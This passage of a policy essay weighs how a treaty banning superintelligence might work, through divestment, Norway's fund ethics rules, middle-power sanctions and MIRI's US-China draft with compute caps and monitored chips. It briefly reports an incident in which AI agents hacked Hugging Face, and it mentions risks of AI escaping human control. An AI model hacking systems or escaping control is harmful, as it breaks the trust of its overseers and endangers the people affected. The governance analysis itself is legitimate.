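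A fund that objects to superintelligence would find it costly to drop the big technology companies. An index fund buys every company in a market in proportion to its value, which keeps fees low and returns close to the market's. Selling its shares in a small bomb maker barely affects those returns. A fund that excluded Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia could fall far behind the market in a good year for technology, and its managers would have to explain the shortfall to pensioners.

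American investors would probably replace most of the investment that a ban drove away. Vanguard and BlackRock, the two largest investors in nuclear weapon producers, are also among the largest shareholders in Microsoft and Alphabet. They do not take sides between rival governments. According to Phenomenal World (2026), both hold shares in American arms companies and in Chinese ones that the Pentagon has blacklisted.

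Gulf states are another source of investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped found Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, in January 2025. Qatar's sovereign fund, a Singaporean state fund and a Canadian teachers' pension plan joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic that September. If Singapore, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, whose leaders signed the Call for Control, joined a ban, they could withhold the kind of money that has gone directly to a developer, which the nuclear treaty's members could almost never do. They would also give up some of the world's most sought-after investments.

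### Refusing new money, sites and contracts

Investors who decline to buy new shares or make a loan affect the company directly, because the money would have gone to it. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that this works much better than selling existing shares. They argue that plenty of others will finance a project that looks profitable. That is probably true of a well-known AI company in a rising market. It is less certain for a very large private funding round, where a few investors supply much of the money and losing one can delay the deal.

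Member governments also control some things that are harder to replace than money. They can decide what companies may do in data centers on their territory, and a developer that loses a site has to find another with enough electricity and a grid connection. Governments could also refuse to buy AI services from any company pursuing superintelligence. This is the kind of pressure with the best evidence in the Textron case, since the company blamed lost orders and export approvals for its decision. However, a ministry that runs on Microsoft's software might need years to switch, whereas Textron's foreign customers could buy other bombs.

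Investors with no moral objection might also respond to a treaty if they thought it made an American ban more likely. If they saw a 5 percent chance that it would eventually lead to a law that halved Anthropic's value, the shares should fall by about 2.5 percent. That is more than in the divestment example, and campaigners would not need to persuade any funds to sell. DuPont's managers reacted similarly when they came to expect limits on CFCs. But the effect would last only as long as investors believed that the United States might adopt the ban.

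### Norway's fund

Norway, which launched the Call for Control with Finland, owns the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.1 trillion in late 2025. Under the ethical guidelines the fund has had since 2004, an independent Council on Ethics recommended companies to exclude, and the central bank, Norges Bank, decided. The fund has long excluded nuclear weapon makers, though Norway has not joined the nuclear ban treaty. If any government were willing to use its investments against superintelligence, Norway's should be among the first.

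In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israeli authorities had used in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, worried that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government. On November 4 parliament voted to suspend ethical exclusions. The fund might otherwise have had to sell up to $230 billion of technology holdings, about 11 percent of its value, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

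Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said those holdings had never been in danger and that the decision "had no root in reality", quoted in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). She knew the council's work from the inside and may well be right. If so, the government suspended its rules to prevent a sale that nobody was about to recommend, which suggests it would resist an actual recommendation even more strongly.

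During the pause, the council can tell Norges Bank about companies that seem to violate the guidelines but cannot recommend excluding them, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The bank can talk to those companies, vote as a shareholder and sell its shares for ordinary investment reasons. In March 2026 a UN working group on business and human rights objected that a fund must be able to exclude companies that breach international norms, as the Norwegian trade union confederation LO (2026) reported.

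A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of Norges Bank, delivered its review on October 15, 2026, less than four weeks after the Call for Control. It proposed that the bank normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and that the council assess companies without recommending action. The committee would also let the fund invest in nuclear weapon makers from allied countries, as NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains.

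Some of the other proposals would protect AI companies in particular. Before excluding a company, the bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad and diversified without it, and whether the company's home country might retaliate. In the opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, the Norwegian consultant Schjerva (2026) calls the result "too big to exclude", meaning that the more powerful a company becomes, the harder it is to hold responsible. Schjerva also says that selling a generic product would not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if the buyer misused it. A chip maker that supplied a superintelligence project could therefore probably stay in the fund.

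The government has not yet adopted the proposals. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go out for consultation before the government made its own proposal, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Two left-wing parties whose votes his minority government needs for its budget attacked the proposed change on nuclear weapons. The pause continues until new rules replace the temporary ones.

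The dispute was about Gaza, so Norwegian politicians might treat a superintelligence ban differently. If parliament ratified a treaty that clearly forbade investment in developers, the government could no longer set the prohibition aside as it could a council's advice. But the treaty would affect the same companies, and Washington would have at least as much reason to object. Norway would probably accept such a clause only if it exempted large, diversified companies, which have the most money for frontier AI.

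The committee prefers influence to exclusion, as do Berk and van Binsbergen, who think investors achieve more by keeping their shares and voting. But votes count for little at some developers, such as Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes, so they can defeat any resolution that Norway supports.

Selling would not achieve much more. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Under the other assumptions of the AI example, its refusal to hold AI companies would raise their cost of capital by about 1.2 basis points. Norway may have more influence as a host for data centers. In July 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large one near Narvik, in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap. The government could ban training a superintelligence there.

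## Whether the United States or China would join later

A ban that hardly affected developers' reputations or funding could still succeed if the American and Chinese governments accepted its rules later. Their leaders might come to agree with the ban. Members might make staying outside so expensive that the two governments gave in. Or a crisis might make both governments want an agreement quickly, and they could start from the treaty's text.

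### How long persuasion has taken

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. American diplomats had proposed the ban on gas, and the United States signed the protocol. The chemical industry, veterans' groups and the army's own Chemical Warfare Service then lobbied against it, and in 1926 the Senate sent it back to committee without a vote.

Richard Nixon asked the Senate again in 1970 to approve the Geneva Protocol. He had just renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought added little to a nuclear arsenal. But American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and he insisted the protocol allowed both. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected that reading. In December 1974, after American troops had left Vietnam, Gerald Ford's officials offered to give up the first use of both in war, with a few exceptions, and the Senate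 approved the protocol unanimously. The United States ratified it in 1975, 50 years after signing, and reserved the right to use chemical weapons against an enemy that used them first.

The norm probably had some influence before then. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt said that civilized opinion had outlawed such weapons and promised that the United States would not use them first. But Germany could have retaliated in kind, so Roosevelt also had a military reason for restraint.

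France and China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had tested one before 1967. France and China were among the five, so they could have joined without giving up their nuclear weapons. France said it would behave as if it had signed, but it did not want to be bound by a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had largely written. China denounced the treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. By the time both joined in 1992, the Cold War was over, inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program, and China wanted to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

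In all three cases the government joined once it had little to lose, and it kept its arsenal. The United States and China could not join a superintelligence ban on similar terms, because exempting them would defeat its purpose.

Two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so persuading an American president would not be enough. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. An ordinary law with the same prohibition as a superintelligence treaty would need fewer votes, but a later Congress could repeal it.

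### Where Washington and Beijing stand

At the UN in September 2026, Donald Trump called plans for international control of AI a "globalist scheme". He compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about climate change (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He also refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

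Before the Call for Control, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had told an audience in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported.

Trump told the General Assembly that his government now calls AI "super intelligence". Americans who hear that foreign governments want to ban superintelligence might therefore think those governments want to ban all AI. A treaty would need a different word or a very clear definition.

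Some of the pressure on Trump comes from American companies. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were heading to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had just rejected. If he turns down the heads of America's leading AI companies, he is unlikely to give in to Norway and Kenya.

Chinese officials take the danger more seriously in public. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), China's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress. The Straits Times (2026) reports, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. But Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering", and Thorbecke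 writes that it sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. It could easily see a ban proposed by American allies the same way.

China is also building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in China and does not include the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). A treaty written in Oslo or Ottawa would compete with this organization for governments' attention. But if some of the founders also signed the ban, they could argue for the ban inside an organization that China wants to succeed.

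The United States and China have started to discuss AI directly. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, and expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

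Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on basic safety measures. But China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the most definite claim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

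Even by Bessent's account, the agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, and companies in both countries can still build whatever they like. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### A plan to force the two powers to join

Conjecture, a London AI company, and Andrea Miotti's ControlAI have proposed a treaty that would not depend on persuading the United States or China. They address it to middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic influence but cannot match either country in AI.

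1. Governments sign, but the treaty takes effect only once its members have at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of the world's population. Until then, no signatory has to confront a superpower.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
3. The treaty sets red lines for AI research done outside an agreed inspection system and attaches a penalty to each. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
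4. All members impose each penalty at the same time. The target knows in advance what it will face, and any retaliation is spread across the whole group.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat a dangerous project as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

Conjecture and ControlAI expect this to lead to a tipping point. As with the trade rules in the ozone treaty, each new member would make staying outside more costly. Eventually either superpower could seriously damage the other by joining, and the one left outside would face sanctions from nearly every other country.

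Only a small part of this plan relies on stigma. The red lines would mark some research as illegitimate, and governments that signed would show one another that they were willing to act, which might help a norm spread. Sanctions also express disapproval. But the plan depends mainly on what the sanctions cost their target, so it could work on a government that felt no shame.

The earlier inequality can show roughly how much sanctions might add. Let *T* be the cost to a non-party of being cut off by the whole world, and *m* the members' share of the world economy. The non-party abstains when

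*S* + *m* × *T* > forgone value

In the earlier example, stigma costs 5, and the forgone value is 70 for a government that sees no risk of catastrophe. Suppose *T* is 150, also an invented number. If the members have 20 percent of the world economy, stigma and sanctions together cost 35, which is less than 70, so the government goes ahead. It would abstain only if members had more than 43 percent.

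The result changes if the government is worried about catastrophe. With stigma alone, it abstains if it puts the risk above 13 percent. Sanctions from a coalition with 20 percent of the world economy lower that threshold to 7 percent. Sanctions would therefore work best on a government that was already worried about catastrophe.

Sanctions on Russia suggest that the real effect could be smaller. Since 2022, countries with more than half of the world's GDP, including the United States, have restricted trade with Russia, whose economy is about 2 percent of the world's. Russia has still kept fighting for more than four years. A coalition of middle powers would have a smaller combined economy and would be sanctioning much larger ones, since the United States has about a quarter of world GDP and China about a sixth.

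### Which coalitions would be large enough

World GDP is roughly $120 trillion a year and world population is about 8.2 billion, so the treaty would need members with a combined GDP of about $24 trillion and 1.6 billion people. The table gives rough shares for some possible coalitions, with GDP at market exchange rates.

Two rows start from published totals. UNCTAD's *After nearly two decades, South–South trade agreement nears entry into force* puts the combined market of a group of developing countries that does not include China at about $18 trillion and more than 4 billion people. The G20 has around 85 percent of the world's GDP and two thirds of its population, according to Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026). Without the United States and China, the G20 has about half of that GDP.

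| Possible coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of population | Reaches both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No, too few people |
| Developing countries in the trade agreement | 15% | 49% | No, too little GDP |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes, narrowly |
| The coalition in the first row plus Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | 36% | 21% | Yes, narrowly |
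| G20 without the United States and China | 42% | 45% | Yes |

Rich countries would find the population requirement harder to meet. India alone could make up the shortfall, since it has almost 18 percent of the world's people, but it has stayed out of the NPT and all three of the recent weapons bans. Without India, Europe and its partners would have to win over most of the largest developing democracies, many of which want more access to AI. The thresholds could be met in principle, but the negotiators would need several large countries that have shown no interest in a ban.

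### Who controls the chips

A coalition's GDP is a poor measure of its leverage over AI, because a few companies control the supply of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has traced that supply chain for its draft treaty. The chain depends on Nvidia's designs, a couple of TSMC plants and machines that only ASML can supply. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need. MIRI thinks anyone outside this chain would find it extremely difficult to copy.

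If the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan joined, the coalition could cut off most of the world's new AI chips. But Washington has leverage over all three, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. It also has leverage over their companies. The Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced chipmaking machines in California, and Taiwan's TSMC already produces advanced chips in Arizona. An embargo would also take time to work, because developers could keep using the chips they had until they broke down or became obsolete.

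An embargo would probably hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. The United States already stops China from buying ASML's best machines and Nvidia's best chips. Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier model, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them as China builds up its own industry. A coalition could deny China little more, so its embargo might help Chinese developers catch up. An American president would then have even less reason to join the treaty unless China joined at the same time.

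### Leicht's objections

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that safety campaigners should stop trying to influence American and Chinese AI development from abroad. He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what such influence would require, but he thinks their plan shows that influencing the two countries this way is not feasible.

One of his objections is that members would have a lot to gain by defecting. The more an embargo hurt the United States, the more Washington would offer a member to break it. It might promise the Netherlands lower tariffs and first access to new models if the Dutch let ASML resume sales. The proposal's best answer is that members would act only once the group was large, so each would bear less of the burden. But if the Netherlands left a coalition with 36 percent of world GDP, the coalition would lose most of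 its leverage over chips, even though its share of GDP would fall by only one percentage point.

Leicht also thinks governments have to fear American retaliation. The Trump administration watches which countries try to regulate American technology companies, and Leicht doubts that the EU could enforce its own AI law if enforcement became a real burden on frontier developers. Imposing penalties together would help only if the United States retaliated equally against all members, but it could single out those that needed it most. Estonia, for example, depends far more on American soldiers than Spain does. Norway has already suspended its fund's ethics rules, partly because it feared they would force the fund to sell American technology shares.

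The plan could also cause a backlash in the United States. Leicht says that American safety advocates are already accused of wanting to import European rules. That accusation would be much harder to answer if foreign governments tried to restrict the American economy without American voters' consent. One reply is that the Trump administration already rejects international governance, so a treaty would lose little goodwill. But Trump will not always be president, and his party lost heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections. A future Congress might consider its own ban, and foreign sanctions could make that harder to pass. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

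Leicht's last objection is that the plan would require governments to neglect their national interests. Many are short of money and worried about their security, and they would use up scarce influence on a global mission. Supporters answer that survival is the most basic national interest, but Leicht replies that nobody has had much success persuading governments of this. The Call for Control has since shown that the leaders of 20 countries are concerned about AI, though its proposals were testing and shared information, which would burden governments much less than an embargo.

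Supporters can find a better reply in Leicht's own forecast. He expects that AI could move income and power from workers in middle powers to American laboratories, whose profits those workers' governments could not tax. A government that expected this would have a selfish reason to slow frontier AI, even if it did not believe AI could cause human extinction. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage and might use it if they became desperate, though he calls doing so economically suicidal.

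Leicht would rather see middle powers prepare for AI that they cannot stop, by protecting themselves against misuse and planning for its economic effects. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, similarly advises them to build up industries that powerful AI will need, including semiconductors. This would not rule out a ban, because a country with more chip factories would have more leverage. However, Leicht warns that the two strategies compete for the same few experts and the same funding.

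His objections apply most strongly to a coalition that starts imposing sanctions as soon as it reaches 20 percent, and less to one that treats sanctions as a last resort. However, a threat that members are unlikely to carry out would put little pressure on anyone.

### A draft that starts with the two powers

MIRI's draft works the other way round. It is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council, at first consisting only of those two countries, that decides unanimously. A technical body under the council would do the daily work:

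- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored buildings.
- A country that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice and help to ensure that it could not build superintelligence afterwards.
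- If nothing else worked, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence.

MIRI starts with the United States and China because restraint by anyone else would achieve little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of the draft, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI expects most other countries to follow the United States and China, partly in return for access to supervised computing clusters.

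A plan covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) also recommends a deal between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Conjecture and ControlAI want countries without frontier AI to put pressure on those that have it, while under MIRI's draft the United States and China would police everyone else. The plans could still work together, because Conjecture and ControlAI suggest using an inspection system like MIRI's. Pressure from middle powers might therefore bring the superpowers into much the same agreement.

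MIRI admits that the political will for its draft does not yet exist. It suggests that the United States and China begin with small steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other before major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits. The incident channel they agreed on in September and the understanding on military AI that Bessent described look like early steps of this kind, and the two governments took them without any treaty among middle powers.

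### A crisis and a ready text

MIRI thinks an alarming accident or near miss could suddenly create the missing political will, and that governments would then need a text ready for negotiation. Two nuclear cases support this.

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis came two months later, and in July 1963 the three governments agreed on a similar treaty after less than two weeks of negotiations. It entered into force that October.

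After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that requires countries to warn others about nuclear accidents. Diplomats worked from guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had published a year earlier. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed on the first day.

In both cases a text written before the crisis saved time, but neither treaty required a superpower to give up anything it badly wanted. Both superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground, and a duty to warn others is almost no burden. The superpowers' own diplomats had negotiated over tests for years, and both countries belonged to the agency that prepared the guidelines, so neither text came from the superpowers' critics.

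A small crisis of this kind already happened when AI agents hacked Hugging Face. By the end of September 2026, leaders had issued the Call for Control, and the United States and China had agreed on their incident channel, but nobody had agreed to limit development. A worse accident might lead governments to do more, but only if it were frightening enough to change policy and still left people in control. It could also make the race worse if each government blamed the other.

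A treaty written without the United States and China could help them in such a crisis. Its members would already have argued over how to define superintelligence, how to measure computing power and what inspectors need to see in a data center. Some would have trained inspectors whom neither superpower had chosen. The two countries would save time by borrowing any of this, and doing so would count as joining later even if neither signed the original treaty.

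The treaty could also make it harder for the United States or China to join. An American president who had spent years attacking it as a foreign scheme would find it embarrassing to adopt. Both countries would probably want a veto over changes, which MIRI's draft would give them, but a treaty written by 60 other countries might give them only the same vote as every other member. Members could rewrite the treaty to suit them, but that might not be enough. The United States refused to join the 1982 Law of the Sea convention because of its rules on seabed mining. In 1994 other countries changed those rules, largely to meet American objections, but the Senate has still not approved the convention.

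The treaty's drafters could reduce these problems by putting the definitions and inspection methods in separate annexes, which the two powers could adopt without accepting the sanctions or the political language. They could also write the treaty so that it binds neither the United States nor China until both have joined. If the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, each government would want that assurance before it gave anything up. The condition should apply only to those two countries. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years later some still have not.

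### Whether there is enough time

The argument from stigma works only if the norm has time to spread before anyone builds superintelligence. The weapons campaigns give some idea of how long that might take.

| Ban | Campaign launched | Treaty in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | October 1992 | March 1999 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cluster munitions | November 2003 | August 2010 | 6 years 9 months |
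| Nuclear weapons | April 2007 | January 2021 | 13 years 9 months |
| Autonomous weapons | April 2013 | No treaty as of December 2026 | More than 13 years so far |

If the campaign against superintelligence began with the public statement of October 2025, a ban would enter into force in March 2032 at the pace of the landmine campaign and in mid-2039 at the pace of the nuclear one.

Joining later would take even longer. China was quick to join the ozone treaty, yet it took almost four years from the treaty's adoption, even with a fund to cover its extra costs.

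Some forecasters expect superintelligence much sooner. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down by a lot. It puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. AI that good would be superintelligence or close to it. If these forecasters are right, governments that began negotiating in January 2027 would have only just finished their text by then.

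The forecast could be wrong. The forecasters rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Not long ago, even the one who expected automated AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. Their forecasts have changed quickly and could change back. In late 2025, the full version of MIRI's draft cited independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

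If negotiations began in January 2027, a treaty would probably take effect in mid-2029 at the earliest. If superintelligence came in 2033, that would leave about four years to bring in the United States and China. Four years might be enough for a government that already wanted to join, but not for persuasion as slow as it was with the Geneva Protocol and the NPT. Middle powers would also need time to reach the 20 percent thresholds, and an embargo would need more time to gradually reduce the supply of chips. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, neither persuasion nor sanctions would work soon enough.

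A crisis could still lead to an agreement within months, and governments could base it on a treaty not yet in force, or even on an unfinished draft. Countries that want a ban therefore have good reason to publish workable definitions and inspection rules in 2027, even if only a few are ready to sign.
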